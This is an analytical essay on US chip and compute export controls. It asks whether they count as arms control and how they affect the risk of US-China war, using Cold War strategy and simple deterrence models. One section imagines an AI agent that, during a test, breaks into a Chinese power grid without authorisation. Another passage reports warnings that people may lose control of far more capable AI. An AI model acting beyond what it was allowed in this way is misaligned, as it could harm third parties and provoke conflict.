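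Other scholars blame weapons for the risk of war. When attacking is easier than defending, deterrence weakens, striking first in a crisis becomes an advantage, and each state's precautions alarm its neighbours. For these scholars, the purpose of arms control is stability, so governments should limit weapons suited to attack and permit those suited to defence or retaliation. Maurer places Schelling, Halperin and Bull in this group. Because supporters of stability think the danger comes from weapons' technical features, they want permanent agreements and dislike partial ones. Their critics doubt that weapons divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising kinds, and this doubt is stronger for chips because they have so many civilian uses.

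The remaining explanation is that particular states cause war. A government may be warlike by ideology, as Nazi Germany was, or its leaders may find foreign disputes useful at home. A rising power may want to revise an order that favours others. On this view, peace depends on the satisfied powers being strong enough to deter the rest, and the purpose of arms control is to gain an advantage. A state can do this by limiting its adversary more strictly than itself, or by setting equal limits on a weapon that would help the adversary more.

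Maurer does not regard this as a cynical ploy, because limiting an aggressor's access to advanced weapons technology can keep the peace if the aggressor holds back when it expects to lose. Rome disarmed Carthage, and the victors of the First World War tried to do the same to Germany. Academic supporters of this approach during the Cold War included Donald Brennan, who had edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, and American leaders privately judged proposals by which side they would favour. People who think this way treat an agreement as a temporary tool that might postpone a contest until conditions improve, or shift it from the number of weapons to their quality.

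Maurer offers several explanations for why the other side would sign. One government may trick the other, or a weak leader may want the popularity that a treaty brings, which is how some observers explain Gorbachev's concessions. The two sides may also make different forecasts or gain different things. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States kept ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, but it promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in its own region.

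The theory behind advantage also has weak points. Scholars disagree about which states are prone to war, and about how much extra military capability adds to deterrence compared with resolve or the stakes in a dispute. Some think that even a small nuclear arsenal deters so well that the rest of the military balance hardly matters. If they are right, a lead in AI chips would do little to deter China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons. Maurer argues that agreements are most likely to last when they serve several of the three purposes at once, and his main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

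### Whether advantage fits the 1961 definition

Schelling and Halperin's purposes are results that arms control should achieve, and Maurer's three purposes are ways to achieve the first of them, a lower risk of war. Advantage, one of Maurer's three, can therefore be added to the 1961 scheme as a theory of how to prevent war, without changing the definition of arms control.

Governments can seek an advantage through arms control and still be cooperating, as long as the rival has accepted a limit. They may sign an agreement while each hopes to gain more than the other, and Schelling expected individual measures to be biased. In 1922 the American and Japanese governments both wanted an edge, but each also accepted limits that the other wanted.

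Applying the argument to an embargo replaces the definition of arms control, because the rival has agreed to nothing and only the hope of keeping the peace is left. By that standard, a larger defence budget would also count if its supporters sincerely meant to deter an attack. Maurer writes mostly about negotiated limits, though he also includes terms that victors imposed on Carthage and Germany, which are hard to call cooperation.

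A policy of denial can therefore share a purpose with arms control without being arms control. It may even make war less likely. But a government that acts without its rival's consent has to enforce the policy while the rival tries to defeat it, and there is a long record of how well such enforcement worked during the Cold War.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo on military technology for the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. The members never gave CoCom treaty status.

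CoCom involved plenty of cooperation, but only between suppliers. The Soviet Union had promised nothing, so the embargo fails the test for arms control even though many governments took part. It also lacked the sanction that Schelling saw behind the test moratorium, because the Soviet Union could expect no American restraint in return for respecting CoCom and had good reason to evade it.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, describe how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were assigned to steal foreign technology. Some Western companies sold it knowingly. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at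 first, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Whether CoCom worked depends on what it was for. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite the embargo. The West did keep a technological lead, but it is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to it. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control effort and so was judging his own programme, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on central planning. Soviet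 managers had quotas to meet, so they had little reason to risk production by adopting new technology, even when the KGB had stolen it.

Lind and Mastanduno think China is a harder target because its companies are much better at absorbing technology. Their evidence includes the phone Huawei released in 2023 with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and the AI model DeepSeek released in January 2025, which was trained on relatively few, less advanced chips. They suggest that scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. The examples show that Chinese companies can make progress under the controls, but they don't show that the controls sped up that progress. Lind and Mastanduno concede that using older chips is more expensive and takes more energy.

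Lind and Mastanduno draw two more lessons from CoCom. One is that controls that start narrow tend to spread, because civilian and military technology overlap, governments use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians attack one another for leniency. The other is that controls strain alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied its sanctions to European companies doing business with the Soviet Union, and European governments told those companies to fulfil their contracts.

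Export controls tend to spread to more products partly because one government sets them alone. Two governments negotiating a limit have to specify where it stops, but a government that wants to keep a rival behind can always find another product that would help the rival catch up.

CoCom came closest to arms control when State Department officials proposed using the embargo to bargain, easing technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control measures. But American companies complained that they could not plan around controls that Washington kept switching on and off for diplomatic reasons, and allied governments did not want CoCom to become a political tool.

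### A ban, a capped licence and an offer of repeal

Applying the two conditions to three kinds of chip policy helps show which policies count as arms control. Published work does not seem to have classified them this way, so the classifications here are inferences.

The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would not be arms control, because nothing China did with its armed forces would end it. That holds even if the ban is temporary, unless Washington ties its expiry to Chinese conduct. If the ban made war less likely, it would be successful deterrence. It would start to resemble arms control if Washington accepted a comparable limit, for example if both governments agreed to keep a certain class of chip out of their weapons.

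The H200 rule, a capped licence, is best described as regulated trade with some denial in it. It looks more like arms control because it sets a ratio, as the naval treaty of 1922 did. But Japan agreed to the naval ratio, and the United States accepted a ceiling on its own fleet. Under the H200 rule, American companies can buy as many chips as they like, and China has made no promise about the chips it produces or buys elsewhere. Beijing's own restrictions on H200 imports were meant to help Chinese chipmakers, so they don't count as restraint either.

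Offering to repeal a chip ban in return for limits can be arms control, depending on which limits Washington asks for. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had reversed the decision, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Each government had made a concession, but as far as the reports show, neither accepted any limit on its military capability, so this was a trade deal rather than arms control.

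Suppose instead that Washington offered to lift a chip ban if both countries agreed to keep AI systems from launching nuclear weapons on their own. Both would be safer from an accident, and each would hold back on condition that the other did. The offer would be a proposal for arms control, and it would become arms control if China accepted. The case is less clear if Washington asks for limits on Chinese forces alone. China might agree because it wants the chips, and Maurer would call the result arms control for advantage, but by the 1961 definition it counts as arms control only if the limits also make China safer or save it money.

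Lind and Mastanduno think the 2025 episode shows that such bargains are flawed because a control loses its military purpose once officials start trading it for other things. That objection is fair if the aim is to keep China behind. But if Washington will never give up a control, it cannot offer to lift it in exchange for Chinese restraint. The better policy depends partly on whether China would accept any restraint.

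### Gray's political objection

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. He reasoned that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they have in arms control, and he called this the Arms Control Paradox.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, recalls Gray's shorter version, that arms control works best when needed least. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, which still calls Gray's books seminal (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). He points out that the United States has no need of an arms control agreement with Britain or France. It might want one with China, but in his view Beijing is building up its nuclear forces to expand its power at America's expense and will not give up that goal for the sake of stability.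 He favours keeping communication open while avoiding negotiations.

If Gray is right, no measure between the United States and China can meet the condition of a shared interest, and the argument for seeking a relative advantage becomes much stronger. Gray's view and that argument both start from the belief that political aims cause wars.

The end of the Cold War gives Gray some support. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, observes that it was relatively easy to agree on nuclear limits and cuts once the ideological antagonism between the superpowers had gone. Jervis likewise credited the successes of the Gorbachev years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. He also found it hard to name a single war that was inadvertent in the sense that both sides, immediately after it began, would have preferred to return to the peace they had just left, which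 is a problem for a theory built around wars that nobody wants.

Hostile states can sometimes exercise restraint in arms. The nuclear test moratorium began in 1958, when the superpowers were plainly hostile, and Jervis notes that even during the Second World War the belligerents refrained from using poison gas. Larsen and Wirtz quote Bull's explanation that two states locked in a political and ideological conflict can still recognise a common interest in avoiding a ruinous nuclear war. Schelling made an exception for a rival that has already decided to attack and is preparing to do so.

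Agreements and good relations may also each help produce the other. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* answers this kind of criticism by arguing that pursuing restraint can help create or reinforce better political relations. The thaw of the late 1980s cannot settle whether it does, because relations and arms control were improving at the same time.

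Gray's paradox is more convincing as a claim about which subjects rivals can agree on. A government that badly wants to change the balance of power may still not want a machine's mistake to start a war. Political opposition should therefore hinder limits on total compute, which affect who will be stronger in ten years, more than it hinders precautions against accidents. Recent events fit this pattern. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and two months later Washington tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

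## Whether compute measures make war less likely

Whether a compute measure makes war less likely depends on what causes war. Jervis contrasted two explanations. In the spiral model, states that mostly want security can frighten one another into fighting. In deterrence theory, wars start when an ambitious state sees that nobody is strong or determined enough to stop it. Chip controls therefore look dangerous under the spiral model but prudent under deterrence theory.

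### The spiral model and deterrence theory

The spiral model starts from the security dilemma: many of the things a state does to protect itself leave other states less secure. Its neighbours respond by arming, the state takes their response as a sign of hostility, and it arms further. Jervis adds that each side makes matters worse by failing to see how its own behaviour looks from abroad. The usual example is 1914. Deterrence theorists prefer the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made allowances for Germany's supposed security needs and got a war anyway. (Jervis warns in a footnote that neither case closely matches the model it usually illustrates.)

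Suppose U.S. chip controls slow the Chinese military's use of AI in targeting and planning. A deterrence theorist would expect Beijing to become less confident of winning a war and so less willing to start one. Someone who believes in the spiral model would expect Chinese leaders to conclude that Washington wants to keep China weak, perhaps to coerce it later, and to respond by spending more on missiles, spies and chip factories. American officials would then cite that spending as a reason for tighter controls.

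Public statements do not show which of these is happening. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state account, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on rented compute. But a government would object to losing access to chips whether it feared an attack or only wanted the business.

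Jervis thought the two theories were compatible in principle, because deterrent threats and reassuring promises are both conditional. A state has to convince its rival that it will respond if attacked and hold back if not. The chip controls convey neither message, since they apply however China behaves. They may strengthen a threat that Washington makes elsewhere, by preserving the military edge behind it, but they don't make American restraint more believable.

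He also argued that arms control becomes pointless or even dangerous if leaders believe they must be superior at every level of fighting to deter war. Two rivals cannot both be superior, so under this belief only one can be secure. Sullivan's call for as large a lead as possible applied to technologies rather than armies, but it leaves Beijing in much the same position as the rival that cannot be secure.

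### Gavin's criticism of Schelling

While Schelling was writing about how to make both superpowers safer, he was also working out how to frighten one of them. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that people who treat Schelling as the father of stability often overlook this.

Gavin's main evidence is a memo by Schelling on the West Berlin crisis, which President Kennedy read in July 1961. Soviet-bloc forces surrounded the city and far outnumbered the troops that could come to its aid. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should choose targets to send a message rather than for their military value. Gavin takes this to mean being ready to fire a demonstration shot at Soviet territory. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president.

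Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official under Kennedy, later objected that the idea could lead to escalation. If the Americans used three weapons, he argued, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. At some point somebody would decide that sending messages no longer mattered and that the sensible thing was to get the benefit of a full first strike.

*Strategy and Arms Control* appeared in the same year and described both superpowers as partly trapped by their military technology. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained how a state could exploit this by manipulating the risk of disaster. According to Gavin, the ideas about arms control helped to produce the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, while the ideas about manipulating risk inspired the graduated bombing of North Vietnam. Schelling also discussed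 using nuclear weapons in a similar campaign to coerce China.

The two projects contradict each other less than they seem to. Jervis had argued that some risk of losing control has to remain, because that risk makes leaders cautious. If crises seemed perfectly safe, governments would start more of them. A strategist can therefore want to reduce the danger without eliminating it. Gavin's criticism is more convincing when it concerns a single government in a single crisis. A government that tries to reassure and frighten its rival at the same time cannot expect the rival to believe the reassurance.

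American officials describe the country's lead in AI as protection, but it would also be useful for coercion. Chinese planners cannot tell from the number of American data centres which use Washington intends.

### Striking first

Schelling called the danger of a war that neither side wants "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose a state would lose an amount *a* if it struck first, *b* if it were struck first, and nothing if peace continued. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *q* × *b*. The state strikes when that loss is greater than *a*, which happens when *q* is greater than *a*/*b*.

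In this example, a state that waits and is attacked loses 100 (b). If the rival's weapons are hard to destroy, striking first brings heavy retaliation, so the loss from doing so (a) might be 60. The state then waits unless it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If new technology exposes the rival's weapons and a falls to 20, the state strikes once it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. If each government in a crisis puts the chance of attack at 30%, both wait when a is 60 but strike when a is 20, even though both prefer peace. Each can also work out how nervous the other has become, which gives it a further reason to expect an attack.

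AI could lower a by finding weapons that now survive because they are hidden. These are mainly missile submarines and mobile launchers, which a system that could sift enough sonar and satellite data might help locate. AI might also help an attacker disrupt the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Jervis thought governments could reduce the vulnerability of those networks but never eliminate it. How far AI will change any of this is uncertain and depends on sensors and physics as well as compute.

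Denial measures could keep China from building such a system, which would keep American nuclear forces hidden and the Chinese value of *a* high. But they leave the United States free to build one. If it did, the American value of *a* would fall, and Chinese leaders would have better reason to fear a first strike. Whether one-sided denial makes a crisis safer therefore depends on what the American military does with its own compute.

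Jervis pointed out that the standard calculation also ignores how well a state expects to do if peace lasts. Let v be the value of continued peace to the state, which is negative if the state expects to lose from it. The state now strikes when q is greater than (a + v)/(b + v). With a at 20 and b at 100, a state that values peace at 40 waits until the chance of attack passes 43%. If it values peace at −10, the threshold is 11%. At −20 the threshold falls to zero, and if v is lower still, the state would attack even if it were certain that its rival would not.

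Chip denial can change how a state sees its future without changing any weapon. A China that expected permanent inferiority would have less reason to hold back from war in a crisis than one that expected to prosper.

### Deterring AI dominance with sabotage

The same problem arises in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival develop AI capable of dominating it. The threatened power would spy on the project, then quietly disrupt it, then attack it openly with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would seek dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured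 destruction, and argues that it already exists.

The proposal favours stability in one respect. A state that loses its data centres still has hackers and missiles, so it can attack the other side's data centres in return, and striking first does not prevent retaliation. This would change if the best cyber weapons were AI systems running in those data centres, because the state that struck first could disable the other side's weapons and keep its own.

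Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that threats of sabotage could make the competition more dangerous. A state relying on mutual assured destruction threatens to retaliate if attacked, but the sabotage proposal has it threaten to attack a rival that has not used force. The calculation for first strikes shows the danger. If a state would lose 5 units by carrying out covert sabotage and 100 by being dominated by its rival, it should act once it thinks domination is more than 5% likely. States would wait longer if sabotage carried a larger loss, but the proposal relies on sabotage being easy.

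Other critics have asked how a government would know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that rivals would have to observe one another's progress, which is difficult. They could miss an advance in algorithms that needed no new buildings, or mistake ordinary commercial growth for a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought that a red line set at the point where AI systems improve themselves would come too late and be too hard to see. He wanted an earlier, clearer one.

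US compute measures would not do much to solve this problem. Washington could use location checks on exported chips to learn where American processors are, but Beijing would learn nothing from them about what happens in American data centres. A growing American lead would also give China more reason to consider sabotage. The best hope for the proposal may be that winning the race looks less attractive than it did, because the winner would also be in danger if people lost control of its AI systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people may not be able to keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

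### Preventive war

A state may also start a war when it sees no sign of an attack, because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell attributed such wars to a promise that nobody can enforce. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength in order to avoid a war now. But the declining state knows that the rising state will have good reason to break that promise once it is strong.

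Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 today and 4 in the future. The winner of a war now would get both the present and future value, but fighting would leave each side 0.1 worse off. A state with a 50% chance of winning can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4 from fighting now.

If the declining state's chance of victory will later fall to 20%, peace can give it at most the whole of today's stake, worth 1, plus whatever the stronger rival will concede later. The rival could then get 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.1 by fighting, so it would concede no more than 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, less than the 2.4 it can get by fighting at once. If its chance will fall only to 40%, the rival could get 2.3 by fighting and might concede as much as 1.7. Peace could then be worth 2.7, more than fighting at once.

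With these numbers, fighting becomes worthwhile if the fall is to below about 33%. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one because the two governments can adjust their bargain as it happens. If each side expected to lose 0.35 from a war instead of 0.1, even the fall to 20% would no longer make fighting worthwhile, and 0.35 is only 7% of everything at stake. Both sides would lose far more than that in a nuclear war, so a deliberate all-out war between the United States and China seems unlikely on this argument. The argument applies better to sabotage, a blockade, or a war that leaders wrongly expect to keep small.

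Denying China compute can change which country fears decline. If the controls work, China has a reason to go to war while it is still strong. If China would otherwise catch up quickly, the controls may instead calm people in Washington who would want to go to war before it did. Supporters and critics of denial can therefore both cite the danger of preventive war, and they disagree mostly about which government would be tempted to start one.

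The American oil embargo on Japan is the obvious historical warning that cutting off a resource can provoke an attack. In the summer of 1941, while Japan was fighting in China, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil. Japanese leaders saw their reserves running down and attacked in December. Chips are a weaker form of pressure, because an army with fewer advanced chips can keep operating with slower software, while a fleet without oil cannot move. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but he also mentioned a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which does not suggest that Beijing feels desperate for American hardware.

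This comparison would be less reassuring if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to decide who rules the world. American officials encourage that belief when they speak of a race for global dominance. So far, China has responded to four years of chip controls by retaliating on trade and spending heavily on Chinese chips, and has not visibly moved toward war over compute. This is some evidence that Beijing sees the controls as causing a gradual loss it can manage.

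### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China, and it produces most of the world's advanced AI chips. Beijing claims the island and has never renounced the use of force to take it. People disagree about whether denying chips to China makes an attack more or less likely.

Some argue that denying China chips raises the risk of war because it leaves Beijing with less to lose. Fighting would probably destroy the Taiwanese factories or cut them off from the foreign tools and materials they need. If Chinese companies depended on those factories, Beijing would have a strong reason for restraint, which people in Taiwan call the silicon shield. Controls weaken this shield by taking away the chips in advance. Beijing might even see an advantage in war, because losing the factories would now hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones.

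Some argue that denying China compute makes war less likely by making Beijing less sure it would win. An invasion of Taiwan across a hundred miles of sea would be extremely complicated, and better AI could help China coordinate it, find targets and defeat the defenders' cyber security. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Withholding compute might keep Chinese commanders unsure of success for longer.

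Both effects could be real, and their relative size depends partly on a dispute about deterrence. Strategists have long worried that when neither side dares to use nuclear weapons, a smaller war starts to look safe. If that is true of Taiwan, the conventional balance matters a great deal, and so might the AI that improves it. Jervis thought the worry was overdone, because any fighting between nuclear powers could get out of hand, and an attacker has to fear that even if it expects to win locally. On his view, a modest difference in military AI should change Beijing's decision very little.

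The claim about the silicon shield also has a weakness, because losing access to chips would be a small part of the harm China would risk in a war over Taiwan. It would also face sanctions, a possible blockade, huge casualties and some risk of nuclear war. The loss of chips might tip a close decision, but it seems unlikely to have much influence on leaders who care about the island for reasons of nationalism and regime security.

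Both camps usually understate how much the type of export control matters. Controls on chipmaking tools keep China from building its own replacements for Taiwan's chip factories, while controls on chips keep it from buying what those factories make. Selling chips but withholding tools would preserve Beijing's stake in Taiwan's safety, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued for keeping China dependent on Taiwan in roughly this way. Withholding both leaves China with the least to lose from a war over Taiwan. But that stake also depends on Beijing's own choices, and Beijing has been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip.

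Politics probably affects the risk of war more than chips do. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi pressed Washington to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support the island's independence. Global Times quotes a Chinese scholar who called that statement an important part of the talks. If Beijing decides that it is losing Taiwan permanently, it may act whatever the state of its data centres.

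### An intrusion mistaken for an attack

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often by using other computers. If one broke into a foreign network by mistake, the intrusion could look like the work of a state's cyber unit. For example, if an American company's agent entered the control systems of a Chinese power grid during a test, Chinese investigators could trace it to an American data centre within hours. They could not easily find out whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and if the two countries were already in a crisis, they might not have time to try.

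Some invented numbers show how this could start a war. Before the intrusion, Chinese leaders put the chance of an American attack at 5%. They think they would have an 80% chance of seeing an intrusion like this one at the start of an attack, and a 10% chance of seeing one if no attack were coming. After the intrusion, they should put the chance of an attack at about 30%. That is below the 60% threshold at which a state with well-protected forces would strike first, but above the 20% threshold for a state that sees a large advantage in striking first.

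A warning from Washington would help only if it were hard to fake. A government planning an attack would also call the intrusion an accident, so a denial alone leaves the estimated chance of an attack at 30%. Suppose Washington can also shut the agent down and hand over records of what it did. If it would do this in 90% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, the estimate falls to about 9%. A communication channel is therefore more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence they will send through it.

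In the nearest Cold War parallel, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down over Cuba against Moscow's wishes. Jervis says the incident convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. Kennedy feared error further down the chain of command rather than Khrushchev's intentions, and this fear made him look for a settlement. An unauthorised act can therefore also push leaders toward caution.

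Liao agrees that AI errors in war could be disastrous, but he told VOA that concrete scenarios of how such an error would start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. So far the argument for this danger relies on analogy and on conjecture about what AI agents might do. Compute controls do little to reduce the danger, because a single agent can cause an incident with a small fraction of the compute used to train its model.

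### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing have tried to deal with military mistakes separately from chips, but chips have kept coming up. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

The main result came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which meets the two conditions for arms control. Yet neither had announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the commitment may have changed nothing. It also has no verification, and neither side can inspect the software in the other's command system.

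The United States and China returned to AI risk during trade negotiations in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that the system would let either side flag AI incidents that threatened national security. The Chinese side described the exchanges as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

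Five days later the two governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, although the White House calls it a dialogue on super intelligence and Beijing calls it a dialogue on AI. The American text says the next exchange is due "by" November, and the Chinese text says "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the White House's November deadline.

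Bessent spoke about the plan again on 10 or 11 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he told an American audience the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings. He also said he hoped they would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

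Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new controls on rented compute took effect the same day, Morrison Foerster notes. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment is wider and would cover a drone choosing its target, whereas the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

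There is little evidence for either. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which is broader than Bessent's version and does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Even a strict rule could become a formality because, as Liao warned, commanders under pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends.

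The presidents' wider positions on AI are also unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two men in its headline, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue by early December. Officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange.

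The incident channel is the most promising step so far, because it addresses a danger that both countries face and requires neither to accept inferiority. But it is useful only if both countries answer when the other calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often treated military contacts as a favour that it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most.

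### Verdicts on the US measures

Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how each of these measures affects the likelihood of war, so the conclusions here are inferences. They assume that the measures work roughly as intended.

The existing controls on chips, memory and tools probably have a small effect on the likelihood of war, and it is unclear whether they raise or lower it. They may slow Chinese military AI, which helps if Beijing is waiting for a chance to attack. They also worsen China's prospects, which could make war more likely, but the loss has been gradual and Chinese companies have found ways around part of it. The case that the controls help prevent war would be stronger if Washington showed that it was not using its lead to threaten China's nuclear forces.

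The H200 rule should slightly lower the risk of war. Sales ease China's sense of decline and give it some interest in keeping Taiwanese factories running, and the chips are old enough to limit the military gain. But Nvidia is no longer shipping under the rule, so the practical effect is close to zero.

The remote-access rule works in the opposite direction because it closes a legal outlet that made the chip controls easier for China to tolerate. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as bringing rented compute into line with the controls on shipping chips, so Beijing need not see it as greater hostility. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the rule took effect, which suggests the immediate damage was slight. The rule probably has little effect on the likelihood of war, but is more likely to raise it than to lower it.

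The AI Overwatch Act would be worse on this measure if its ban on Blackwell-class chips were permanent. A temporary ban gives Beijing a reason to wait and see, but under a permanent one Chinese leaders would expect to gain nothing from patience and good behaviour, and would therefore value continued peace less.

The Match Act could raise or lower the risk of war more than the other measures, because chipmaking tools determine what China can produce years from now. If allied governments joined in and the controls held, Chinese planners could foresee a steep relative decline while they still had time to act on it, which is when preventive war makes the most sense. The act might still protect Taiwan by keeping China dependent on Taiwan's factories, but only if China could buy their chips. Passing the AI Overwatch Act as well would remove much of that benefit.

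The Chip Security Act would have almost no effect of its own on the likelihood of war. Its location checks would make chip denial harder to evade, and so strengthen whatever effect denial has. They could also reassure a rival if the two countries exchanged the results, but the bill is meant to catch smugglers.

California's and New York's laws probably lower the risk a little by pushing large developers to plan for dangerous failures. The laws can't replace an incident channel, because reports under them go to state officials and may arrive days later, when a crisis between nuclear powers could already be over. The White House accord addresses the danger of a mistaken attack more directly, because it covers unintended break-ins by AI models. Nothing compels the companies to keep their promise, but if they do, the accord may do more to prevent an accidental war than any of the chip controls.

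## Whether compute measures limit the damage if war occurs

If war breaks out, compute policy could still affect how far it spreads, how much it destroys and how soon it ends. Cold War strategists tried to limit a war by sparing cities, keeping communications open so that leaders could stop the fighting, and excluding some weapons.

### Cities, communications and excluded weapons

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, proposed sparing cities in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962. American nuclear forces would aim first at Soviet military targets and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Moscow a reason to spare American cities. The Soviet government rejected the idea. A force able to destroy missiles in their silos looked suited to a first strike, and many military targets were near cities.

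Britain and Germany had tried something similar without an agreement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) recounts that early in the Second World War Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, not because the law forbade it. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler abandoned his restraint and launched the Blitz.

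Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and that states most readily give up weapons that are not especially valuable. Both findings are discouraging for AI, because it is useful to armies and civilian industry has spread it so widely that Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable. Any limit would therefore have to cover particular uses, as the US–Chinese commitment on human control of nuclear weapons does.

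Communications matter because a war can go on after both governments want to stop. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link with a radio backup. They used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, partly so Washington could explain the movements of American warships.

A ceasefire also requires each government to be able to reach its own forces. This now depends partly on compute, because armies have moved some command software into commercial data centres. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine's Delta battlefield system runs on the public cloud and the American Maven Smart System runs on Amazon's cloud. An enemy would gain from disabling such a system, but might also prevent leaders from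 ordering their forces to stop.

### One side's losses and both sides' losses

During the Cold War, damage limitation usually meant protecting one's own country with fallout shelters, missile defences and strikes on enemy missiles before launch. Some of these increased the other side's losses.

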